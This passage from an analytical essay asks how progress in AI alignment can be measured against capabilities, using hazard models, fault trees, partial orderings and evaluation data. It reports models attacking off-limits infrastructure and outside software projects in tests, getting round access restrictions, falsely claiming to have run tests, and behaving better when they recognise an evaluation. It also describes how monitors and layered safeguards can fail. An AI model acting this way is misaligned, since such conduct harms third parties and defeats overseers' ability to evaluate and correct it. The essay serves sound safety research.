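Carlsmith makes no claim about where the edge is now or how it has moved. In a later essay on automating alignment research, he describes how the frontier could advance faster than the edge. AI systems might take over most capabilities research while safety work still depended on people, who are slower and scarcer. Unless developers held back, those people probably wouldn't have enough time.

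### Why the edge is hard to find

Carlsmith compares AI development to exploring a dark cave partly covered in toxic slime, which releases poison gas when touched. A heat lamp melts the slime safely, just as safety progress reduces the risk of losing control. But the slime is hard to see, and the explorers have only a weak flashlight, which stands for risk evaluation.

The most direct test of whether a system is safe to build is to build it, but if it turns out to be unsafe, the developer has already gone beyond the safe range of capability. If the system causes no harm, that is some evidence that it is within the range, though an unsafe system can also go a long time without causing harm. The absence of harm doesn't show how much further the range extends. Someone who relied only on experience would therefore always place the limit of that range at or near the current frontier, until something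 went wrong.

For less serious failures, building a model that fails can be an acceptable way to find the capability level at which failure begins. OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more deceptive than the previous model, and the public suffered little harm because OpenAI shelved the release. But a developer whose model permanently escapes human control may not get a second attempt.

Developers therefore have to estimate the edge from capability tests, forecasts and experiments on weaker systems. These estimates could be good enough to guide decisions, but they bring back much of the disagreement that a shared scale was supposed to remove.

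### Counting in doublings and halvings

Risk can serve as a shared scale because work in either field can change it. Define one capability step as the increase in capability that doubles the hazard when safety knowledge stays the same, and one safety step as the knowledge that halves the hazard when capability stays the same. After $m$ capability steps and $n$ safety steps, a starting hazard of $\lambda_0$ becomes

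$$\lambda = \lambda_0 \times 2^{m-n}.$$

If capability progress doubles the hazard four times in a year and safety progress halves it three times, the hazard doubles overall, for example from 0.1 to 0.2 percent a month. Safety falls behind by one doubling that year, whatever the starting hazard. Measuring both kinds of progress by their effect on the hazard gives an exchange rate of the kind Luce and Suppes describe.

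The starting hazard does matter for whether safety progress is enough. If both fields advance by four steps a year, the hazard stays at 0.1 percent a month, and the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is about 11 percent. If safety gains one step more than capabilities every year, the hazard halves yearly, and the total risk over all future years is only about 1.7 percent. So safety has to advance faster than capabilities to make the long-run risk small, as Pachocki implied.

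The scale also works for research that belongs to both fields. A training method that makes models both more useful and better behaved can add a doubling and a halving, so we don't have to assign it to one field.

### Gan's model

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives a much more detailed version of this idea. In its model, a company divides its growing supply of compute between customers, capabilities research and safety research. The model covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this progress takes 18 months.

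The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control. Its hazard is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S},$$

where $F$ is capability, $\dot F$ is how fast it is rising, and $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge. The term $h(F)$ is the danger of having a system of a given capability in use, which accumulates every month. The term $k(F)\,\dot F$ is the danger of moving to a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. Slowing down adds months of the first danger without reducing the total of the second, so a delay helps only if safety research makes good use of it. Adding $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, to $S$ halves both.

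Gan then asks whether a regulator could promise both that the hazard will never exceed 0.0492 a month across three companies, or about 1.6 percent each, and that development will take at most 30 months, which is 12 months longer than at full speed.

Without any safety knowledge, merely having the final system in use would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. A hazard can be above 1 because it is a rate. At that constant rate, the chance of a catastrophe within a month would be 94 percent. The rest is arithmetic:

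| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How far must the hazard fall? | 2.82 ÷ 0.0492 | 57-fold |
| How many halvings is that? | log₂ 57 | 5.8 |
| How long do they take at 2.9 months each? | 5.84 × 2.94 | 17.2 months |
| What share of the time limit is that? | 17.2 ÷ 30 | 0.57 |

If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months won't be enough, and no policy can fulfill both promises.

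The figure of 2.9 months per halving applies only when all compute goes to safety research. With the usual 5 percent of compute, a halving takes about eight months. Twenty times the compute makes learning only 2.7 times faster, because Gan assumes that half of ordinary learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns.

A productivity of 0.57 is also not enough to guarantee success, since a company that spends everything on safety never builds the final system. Gan describes a policy that works at 0.69, leaving an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. The company spends a year entirely on safety research, then follows its original capabilities schedule a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so keeping the original pace takes an eighth of its compute instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. Gan's results don't show whether any policy would work between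 0.57 and 0.69.

With the same numbers, rising capability at full speed multiplies the unprotected hazard from having a system in use by about 1,200 over the 18 months, which is 10.2 doublings. Safety research at its usual share halves the hazard 2.2 times. In this scenario, capabilities therefore advance more than four times as fast as safety when both are measured in factors of two of hazard.

### Where the inputs come from

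That comparison is only as good as its inputs, which are judgments and assumptions. Gan takes the main ones from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for regulation that the forecasting group published in August 2026. They are:

- an 18-month period at full speed, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe
- a 40 percent chance if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it
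- three leading companies
- about a year for a rival to catch up

Gan treats the regulated case as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research must be for such a pause to lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. He finds that a month of research at the usual share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. If the AI Futures Project had guessed 50 percent instead of 40, the same calculation would have given about 5.8 percent.

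The 10.2 doublings depend partly on the same guess, because Gan starts from the hazard that the company faces with its safety research and works backwards to what the hazard would have been without it. If he assumed that safety research was more productive, the numbers of halvings and doublings would rise by the same amount. The difference between them would stay at eight doublings, but that depends on his assumption about how danger rises with capability.

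Many people would also put the overall risk far below 75 percent. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, treats that figure as the upper end of a range, adds a case with 25 percent, and presents the numbers as a scenario rather than as estimates. The required productivity stays at 0.57 under a lower risk only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the ceiling stayed at 0.0492 and the full-speed risk were 25 percent, the final system would need about 3.6 halvings, and the required productivity would fall to about 0.35.

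As Gan says, nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard, so there is no way to check which of these figures is most accurate. The model's main contribution is to show how much depends on that productivity.

### Whether risk falls smoothly

Gan's formula makes the convenient assumption that each unit of safety knowledge removes the same fraction of the remaining hazard, which may not be true of real safety work.

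If people wander into a building at random through five unlocked doors, locking one door keeps out a fifth of them. A capable AI system that was trying to escape control would be more like a burglar who tries every door and is just as likely to get in until all five are locked. The first four locks then count as zero halvings of risk, although they took most of the work and the fifth would be useless without them.

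Progress on individual alignment problems seems uneven, since Leike reported quick success against blackmail but little progress on hard fuzzy tasks. An average over many problems could still be fairly smooth. But if most of the risk comes from one or two hard problems, the average won't help, and a company could spend Gan's 17.2 months on safety research without reducing the hazard much.

A count of halvings over a single year would then be misleading even if somebody could make one, because a field about to solve its last important problem would look stalled.

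### Whether old safety knowledge carries over

Gan's main scenario also assumes that knowledge gained on early systems protects later ones just as well. If half of that knowledge were lost by the time the final system arrived, a company that did all its safety research at the start would need 11.7 halvings to be left with 5.8. Those would take about 34 months at 2.9 months each, which is over the limit before development begins.

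Gan also tests this assumption. When half the knowledge is lost, the policy of learning first works only if safety research is more productive than his fitted value. With no loss, a year-long pause for safety research reduces total risk most if it comes at the beginning, but if half the knowledge is lost and stronger systems make safety research three times as productive, the best start is about nine months in. Waiting is also risky because the hazard may pass the ceiling before the pause begins.

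There is little evidence on how much knowledge carries over from one generation of models to the next. Encouragingly, reinforcement learning from human feedback has remained useful through many generations. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note that it is often hard to tell whether findings from weaker systems apply to more powerful ones. A method can also work for years and then stop, as Greenblatt expects much current oversight to do.

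Lost knowledge also makes the count ambiguous. Suppose a new model defeats an old monitoring method and the hazard doubles. One person could count this as a capability step, because the model became more dangerous, and another as the loss of a safety step, because the method stopped working. The first count shows faster capabilities progress and the second shows slower safety progress, though the hazard is the same. Measuring total hazard doesn't determine which count to use, so comparing the two fields would still require an agreed rule for dividing up the change.

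### Estimating hazard without catastrophes

Waiting and counting failures would take too long to estimate the hazard in Gan's model. If the true hazard is $\lambda$ a month, the chance of seeing no catastrophe in $t$ months is $e^{-\lambda t}$, which falls to 5 percent when $t$ is about $3/\lambda$. A regulator would therefore need about 61 months without a catastrophe to be 95 percent confident that the hazard is below Gan's ceiling of 0.0492. The development period in his model lasts only 30 months, and the systems would change many times during it.

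Aircraft and nuclear reactor engineers face the same problem in a more extreme form. Aviation regulators want each kind of catastrophic system failure to occur less than about once per billion flight hours. To show this by testing a single aircraft, engineers would have to fly it for more than 340,000 years without a failure.

Engineers deal with this by breaking a rare accident into more common events. In a fault tree, they draw the combinations of smaller failures that could cause the accident, estimate how often each failure happens, and calculate the probability of each combination. If a reactor loses cooling only when two pumps fail, and each fails once in a thousand uses, the chance of losing both is one in a million, provided the failures are independent. Engineers also look for common causes, such as a flood that disables both pumps, and study near misses to see how far an accident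 got before something stopped it.

Part of this method transfers to AI. Suppose a harmful action has to get past three safeguards: the model's own training, a monitor and an isolated computing environment. Researchers can tell a model to attempt sabotage and measure how often the monitor misses it. If each safeguard stopped 99 percent of attempts independently, only one in a million would succeed.

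The weak point is the assumption that the safeguards fail independently. If one in ten of the attempts that beat the first safeguard also beat the other two, one in a thousand would succeed, a thousand times as many as if the failures were independent. Unlike a pump, a misaligned system might look for a moment when all the safeguards can fail, and a monitor built from a closely related model may share its blind spots. Even without these problems, a fault tree includes only the routes to disaster that somebody has thought of, and engineers have far more experience with pumps than anyone has with systems more capable than people.

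A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog proposes relying on about half a dozen overlapping safeguards, or "bumpers". The author expects that no model in the relevant capability range could get past all of them at once, but accepts that this isn't guaranteed and that the approach largely gives up on highly confident arguments for safety. The post also warns that repeatedly using the same tests creates selection pressure that undermines them, which is the problem with hill-climbing on audits.

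Near misses are also harder to use. OpenAI's agents compromised another company's systems during a test. An engineer would ask what fraction of such incidents would end in a lasting loss of control, but the answer would be a guess because nobody has seen the steps that would lead from one to the other.

Measuring relative changes in risk would be easier. If unauthorised actions fell from eight to one per thousand comparable tasks, evaluators could count three halvings without knowing the chance of a catastrophe. But the catastrophe hazard would also have halved three times only if the two risks fell in proportion. Training that stops careless overstepping might have no effect on a system that behaves well until it has a chance to escape. In that case, the measured risk would fall eightfold while the hazard in Gan's model stayed the same.

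## Why no common unit has been agreed, and what can be compared without one

Researchers have proposed hours, compute, capability levels and hazard as shared units, but none has become standard. This is partly because data is missing, but better data alone wouldn't be enough, because alignment and capabilities research overlap and produce different kinds of claims, and alignment tests are easier to distort than capabilities tests. Researchers also disagree about how much each of alignment's many parts matters.

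### Showing a skill and ruling out a failure

Alignment research has to show that failures are absent. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, it also has to limit the worst case, while mainstream AI research reports average performance. A model that behaves well in 999 of 1,000 cases has an excellent average, but a safety claim depends on the remaining case.

Ruling out a failure takes far more testing than showing a skill. To be 95 percent confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than one in a million tasks, evaluators would need about three million independent tests with no misbehaviour, and the result would apply only to tasks like the ones they tested.

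A model that behaves well in one test may still misbehave in another, as GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models worked on extremely hard hacking exercises and could cheat by attacking nearby off-limits infrastructure. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that infrastructure in 55.4 percent of attempts, and Astra never did. AISI then ran a different simulation, in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra took malicious actions, such as trying to get harmful code into outside software projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

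Alignment papers often omit worst-case results too. A pilot study in *Epistemic Norms* covered ten of them. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and all four were about red-teaming or robustness, where such testing is the topic. None cited an independent check of its main claim. The sample is tiny and only one person coded it, so this is weak evidence about the field.

The contrast between the fields is smaller for reliability. "This agent completes 99 percent of bookings" is also a claim about the absence of failures, and it takes about as much testing as "this agent oversteps its authority in at most 1 percent of bookings". Researchers could compare how fast the two failure rates fall. This comparison works well for common, visible faults, but not for faults that are too rare to appear in tests or that appear only when somebody provokes them.

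### Work that counts on both sides

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most prominent case of alignment work that also improves capabilities, according to *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide to projects in the overlap.

Whether RLHF counts as alignment or capabilities research can decide which field appears to progress faster. Suppose alignment produced 4 important results last year and 5 this year, capabilities produced 10 and 12, and neither count includes 3 important results on RLHF from this year. Alignment's total grows by 100% and capabilities' by 20% if the RLHF results count as alignment, but by 25% and 50% if they count as capabilities.

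| RLHF results count as | Alignment | Growth | Capabilities | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 4 to 8 | 100% | 10 to 12 | 20% |
| Capabilities | 4 to 5 | 25% | 10 to 15 | 50% |
| Both | 4 to 8 | 100% | 10 to 15 | 50% |
| Half each | 4 to 6.5 | 63% | 10 to 13.5 | 35% |

These numbers are invented, but moving the boundary between the fields will usually change the smaller field's total by a larger percentage. In the study of three machine-learning conferences, reclassifying the papers on alignment training as non-safety would cut the safety total by a fifth and raise the total for everything else by less than 1 percent.

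Alignment researchers have argued on web forums about where to draw the line. They have proposed or discussed at least four definitions:

| What decides | Where RLHF goes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: alignment research is work whose main goal is to make AI aligned | Alignment, if that was the researchers' goal | Readers have to know people's motives, and someone who is just curious about neural networks fits neither field |
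| Effect: alignment research is work that makes AI more aligned | Both | Effects are hard to predict, and researchers disagree about which ones are good |
| Approach: alignment research studies worst cases and how models think, while capabilities research engineers better average performance | Probably closer to capabilities | Placing a topic is subjective, and most machine-learning research belongs to neither field |
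| Usefulness: capabilities research is anything that makes AI more useful | Capabilities, which then include alignment | The comparison is between a whole and one of its parts |

A sensible way around the dispute is to measure AI systems, for example by how hazardous they are, instead of classifying research as alignment or capabilities. But counting papers, staff or money still requires a boundary between the two.

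The problem also returns in a milder form when evaluators measure systems. A chess program that wins more often is doing more of what its programmers want, so on a loose definition it is better aligned. Defining alignment by what a system is trying to do avoids this, since a weak chess program also tries to win. But evaluators can observe what a model does much more easily than what it is trying to do. If a coding agent says it tested code that it never ran, it may be careless or deceptive, and only deception is clearly an alignment failure on this definition.

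### Models that recognise tests

AI models can often detect that they are in a test, and some behave differently when they do. Temperature readings don't have this problem, because the weather doesn't react to being measured.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use. Each model's score is the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

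Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted, which evaluators usually measure by counting how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that this rate rose from 2 to 20.6 percent in one experimental run. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested 10 to 15 percent of the time in behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3 percent for earlier models. In its 2026 tests, Apollo found rates of 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 and 41.1 percent for Astra at the same reasoning effort, and 50.6 percent for Astra at the highest effort. The tests differ, so these figures don't form a single trend, but newer models had higher rates in each comparison.

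A model can score better than its predecessor on alignment tests simply because it recognises more of them as tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of the tasks it believes are real and in 2 percent of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20 percent of the tests, evaluators measure a misbehaviour rate of 8.4 percent. If its successor is identical except that it recognises half of the tests, they measure 6 percent. Measured misbehaviour has fallen by 29 percent, although the successor behaves no better in real use.

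It is less clear how much awareness changes behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk, describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal features linked to suspecting that a situation was fake. The model then said less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly, and another in which it had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also found only a weak link in open models between recognising a test and acting differently, though its detailed analysis of behaviour covered one model.

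Evaluators already treat the problem as serious. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. Apollo did assess Astra, but concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence either way.

Li and colleagues point out that a model may also recognise a capability test, and then deliberately do badly or use its knowledge of the test to cheat. But recognising a test is usually not enough to let a model solve a problem it otherwise couldn't, while a badly aligned model can behave well until the test ends. With precautions against cheating, a high capability score therefore shows that the model has at least that much skill, but a high alignment score doesn't show that the model is at least that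 well aligned.

Evaluators can also leave out the cases in which a model mentions a test. OpenAI did this after replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's work with Astra and Sol. Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious misbehaviour flags than Sol, which is good evidence that awareness of being tested doesn't explain the whole improvement. But this correction can miss awareness that a model doesn't mention. In six open-weight models, Heidari and colleagues found that internal signs of awareness correlated only weakly (below 0.19) with what the models wrote. Those models are much smaller than Astra, so how much OpenAI's correction missed is unknown.

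### Many parts and no agreed weights

Alignment research involves both making systems pursue the intended goals and checking that they do. With Astra, the first improved and the second got worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than Sol but says its monitorability, or how well monitors can detect misbehaviour, has decreased.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
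|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Misaligned outcomes in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious flags in 54,218 replayed coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Flags for searching for passwords and keys | Fewer | More |
| Signs of misbehaviour in its written reasoning | Easier to detect | Harder to detect |

Anthropic similarly reported that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures but was slightly worse at resisting harmful system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model).

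Whether alignment lags can depend on how much weight each part gets. Suppose alignment has two parts. In one year the first improves 3-fold and the second doesn't improve at all, while capability improves 1.8-fold. If the first part has weight $w$, the weighted geometric mean of the two growth factors is

$$3^{w} \times 1^{1-w} = 3^{w}.$$

Alignment improves 1.73-fold with equal weights, which is less than capabilities, but 1.93-fold with a weight of 0.6 on the first part, which is more. The two fields tie at a weight of about 0.535, so a small disagreement about how important the first part is can change which field appears to have improved more.

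The method of averaging also matters. The ordinary average of 3 and 1 is 2, so alignment would lead even with equal weights. The geometric mean is usually better for growth factors, because it makes a doubling and a halving cancel out. But someone who thinks a system is only as safe as its weakest part would use the lowest factor, which is 1, and conclude that alignment made no progress.

The right weights depend on what people think will go wrong. OpenAI calls the alignment of the model itself the main protection and monitoring an additional layer, which suggests a high weight on alignment. A researcher who expects models to behave well only while they are watched would give monitoring more weight.

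Even if researchers agreed on what is important, they could still disagree about how much weight to give each test. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can measure the alignment of a very advanced system directly, because that would mean deploying it where it could do serious harm. Researchers rely instead on indirect measures, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and have to judge how relevant each one is. These measures also share assumptions and methods, so ten good results may amount to far fewer than ten separate pieces of evidence. *GPT-6 Astra*, a critical review of the system card, goes further and rejects any broad claim about alignment based on scores from everyday tasks.

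Other fields without agreed weights have chosen them by convention. The United Nations' Human Development Index combines health, education and income in a geometric mean with equal weights. People still argue about those weights, but fixing them lets researchers compare countries over time. Alignment researchers could do the same, and the result would be convincing when the gap between the fields was large. If both parts of alignment had improved 4-fold in the example, no choice of weights would put alignment behind capability. In a close case, the choice of weights would largely determine the answer.

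### Whether capability has a natural unit

A sceptic could say that this holds alignment to an unfair standard, because capability has no natural unit either. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a statistical construction, and its single score doesn't show how uneven a model's abilities are. The sceptic could argue that people who accept the ECI should also accept an alignment index built the same way.

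A capability index has an arbitrary unit, but if it predicts results on new tasks well, that is some reason to think it measures a real property. A model's ECI score gives an expected result on every benchmark in the index, including ones the model hasn't been tested on, so later tests can prove the prediction wrong. Such predictions are possible because scores on many capability benchmarks rise together, as Ren and colleagues found.

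There is also some evidence that alignment scores are predictive. OpenAI built two of its tests after it had finished training Astra, and Astra did much better than Sol on both, so its better behaviour carried over to tests it hadn't trained on. But Astra did worse than Sol in AISI's tests of attacks on outside software projects. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs and Sol in 6.3 percent. Astra's greater skill may explain part of this reversal, since a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it attempts. Astra also often suspected a simulation, and AISI doesn't know how much that affected the results.

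Capability indices therefore have stronger predictive support than alignment indices, but this is only a difference of degree. An alignment index could have the same support if its scores reliably predicted behaviour in new situations. Rare failures and the behaviour of deceptive models would be the hardest to predict.

The other possible basis for a common unit is willingness to pay. If customers pay twice as much for one model's work as for another's, the difference means something outside any benchmark. Customers also pay for some alignment, because an agent that deletes files or lies about its work is less useful. But they can't pay to avoid faults they don't notice, and they have little reason to pay to prevent harm that falls mostly on other people. Prices would therefore reflect a larger share of what matters about capability than of what matters about alignment.

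Willingness to pay is even weaker support than prediction. Customers buy a whole model, so the price doesn't show how much they are paying for skill and how much for good behaviour. Prices also respond to competition and computing costs, so a price war can lower them without the models becoming less capable.

### Dominance

Some comparisons don't need a common unit. If one field is ahead on every reasonable measure, which is called dominance, it doesn't matter which measure is best. A student who gets higher marks than a classmate in every subject has done better overall, whatever weight each subject deserves.

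Astra doesn't dominate Sol on alignment, because Astra is harder to monitor and searched for passwords and keys more often. Sonnet 5 doesn't strictly dominate Sonnet 4.6 either, because it did slightly worse on a few measures. Dominance is a demanding standard because a long list of measures will nearly always contain an exception.

To compare the two fields by checking whether all reasonable measures give the same ranking, researchers would have to agree on which measures are reasonable before seeing the results. Otherwise, each side could remove the ones it dislikes. Each measure would also need a legitimate way to compare the fields, such as percentage growth on a ratio scale. Together, the measures would have to cover the parts of alignment that are hard to test, since agreement among ten easy measures is little evidence about what they all leave out.

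### Partial orderings

The economist Amartya Sen developed a less demanding approach for comparing inequality and welfare. He proposed accepting a ranking when all the plausible measures agree on it and leaving other cases unranked, which produces a partial ordering.

In the example with growth of 3-fold, 1-fold and 1.8-fold, researchers wouldn't have to agree on an exact weight:

| Range of weights that people accept for the first part | Growth of alignment | Answer |
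|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.50 | 1.55 to 1.73 | Alignment lags |
| 0.55 to 0.70 | 1.83 to 2.16 | Alignment leads |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 1.55 to 1.93 | No ranking |

Sen applied similar reasoning to comparisons of different people's welfare. In one of his examples, Nero fiddles while Rome burns. Nobody can say exactly how much weight Nero's pleasure should get against other Romans' suffering, but people can still conclude that total welfare fell, because it fell under any plausible weighting.

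The same approach could work for alignment and capability. Suppose experts agree that one point on an alignment scale is worth between half a point and two points on a capability scale. If alignment gains 4 points and capability gains 10, alignment's gain is worth 2 to 8 capability points, which is less than capability's gain across the whole range. If alignment instead gains 6 points, its gain is worth 3 to 12 capability points, so the two gains can't be ranked.

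This approach would require a defensible range of weights or exchange rates, which is easier to agree on than a single value. The range has to include the weights that people who disagree about the danger would choose, or the ranking will depend on whose views were left out. Both scales also need steps of constant size, which few alignment tests have. Researchers would also have to accept "no ranking" as a legitimate result.

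### Thresholds

Researchers can avoid comparing amounts of progress by setting a threshold for each field and checking whether and when the field reaches it. Developers already use similar thresholds. Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework, and the framework then required safeguards even for use inside the company. The edge of Carlsmith's safety range is also a threshold of this kind.

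To compare the fields this way, researchers would have to fix both thresholds in advance and say how they are related. For example, they would need to state the highest acceptable rate at which a model with a given level of cyber capability attacks systems it has no permission to access. They would also need a rule for uncertain results, because the evidence may show only that a field has probably reached its threshold.

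An independent evaluator would then have to check whether the alignment threshold had been met, with enough time and access to look for failures the developer missed. Apollo had three days to test Astra and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them.
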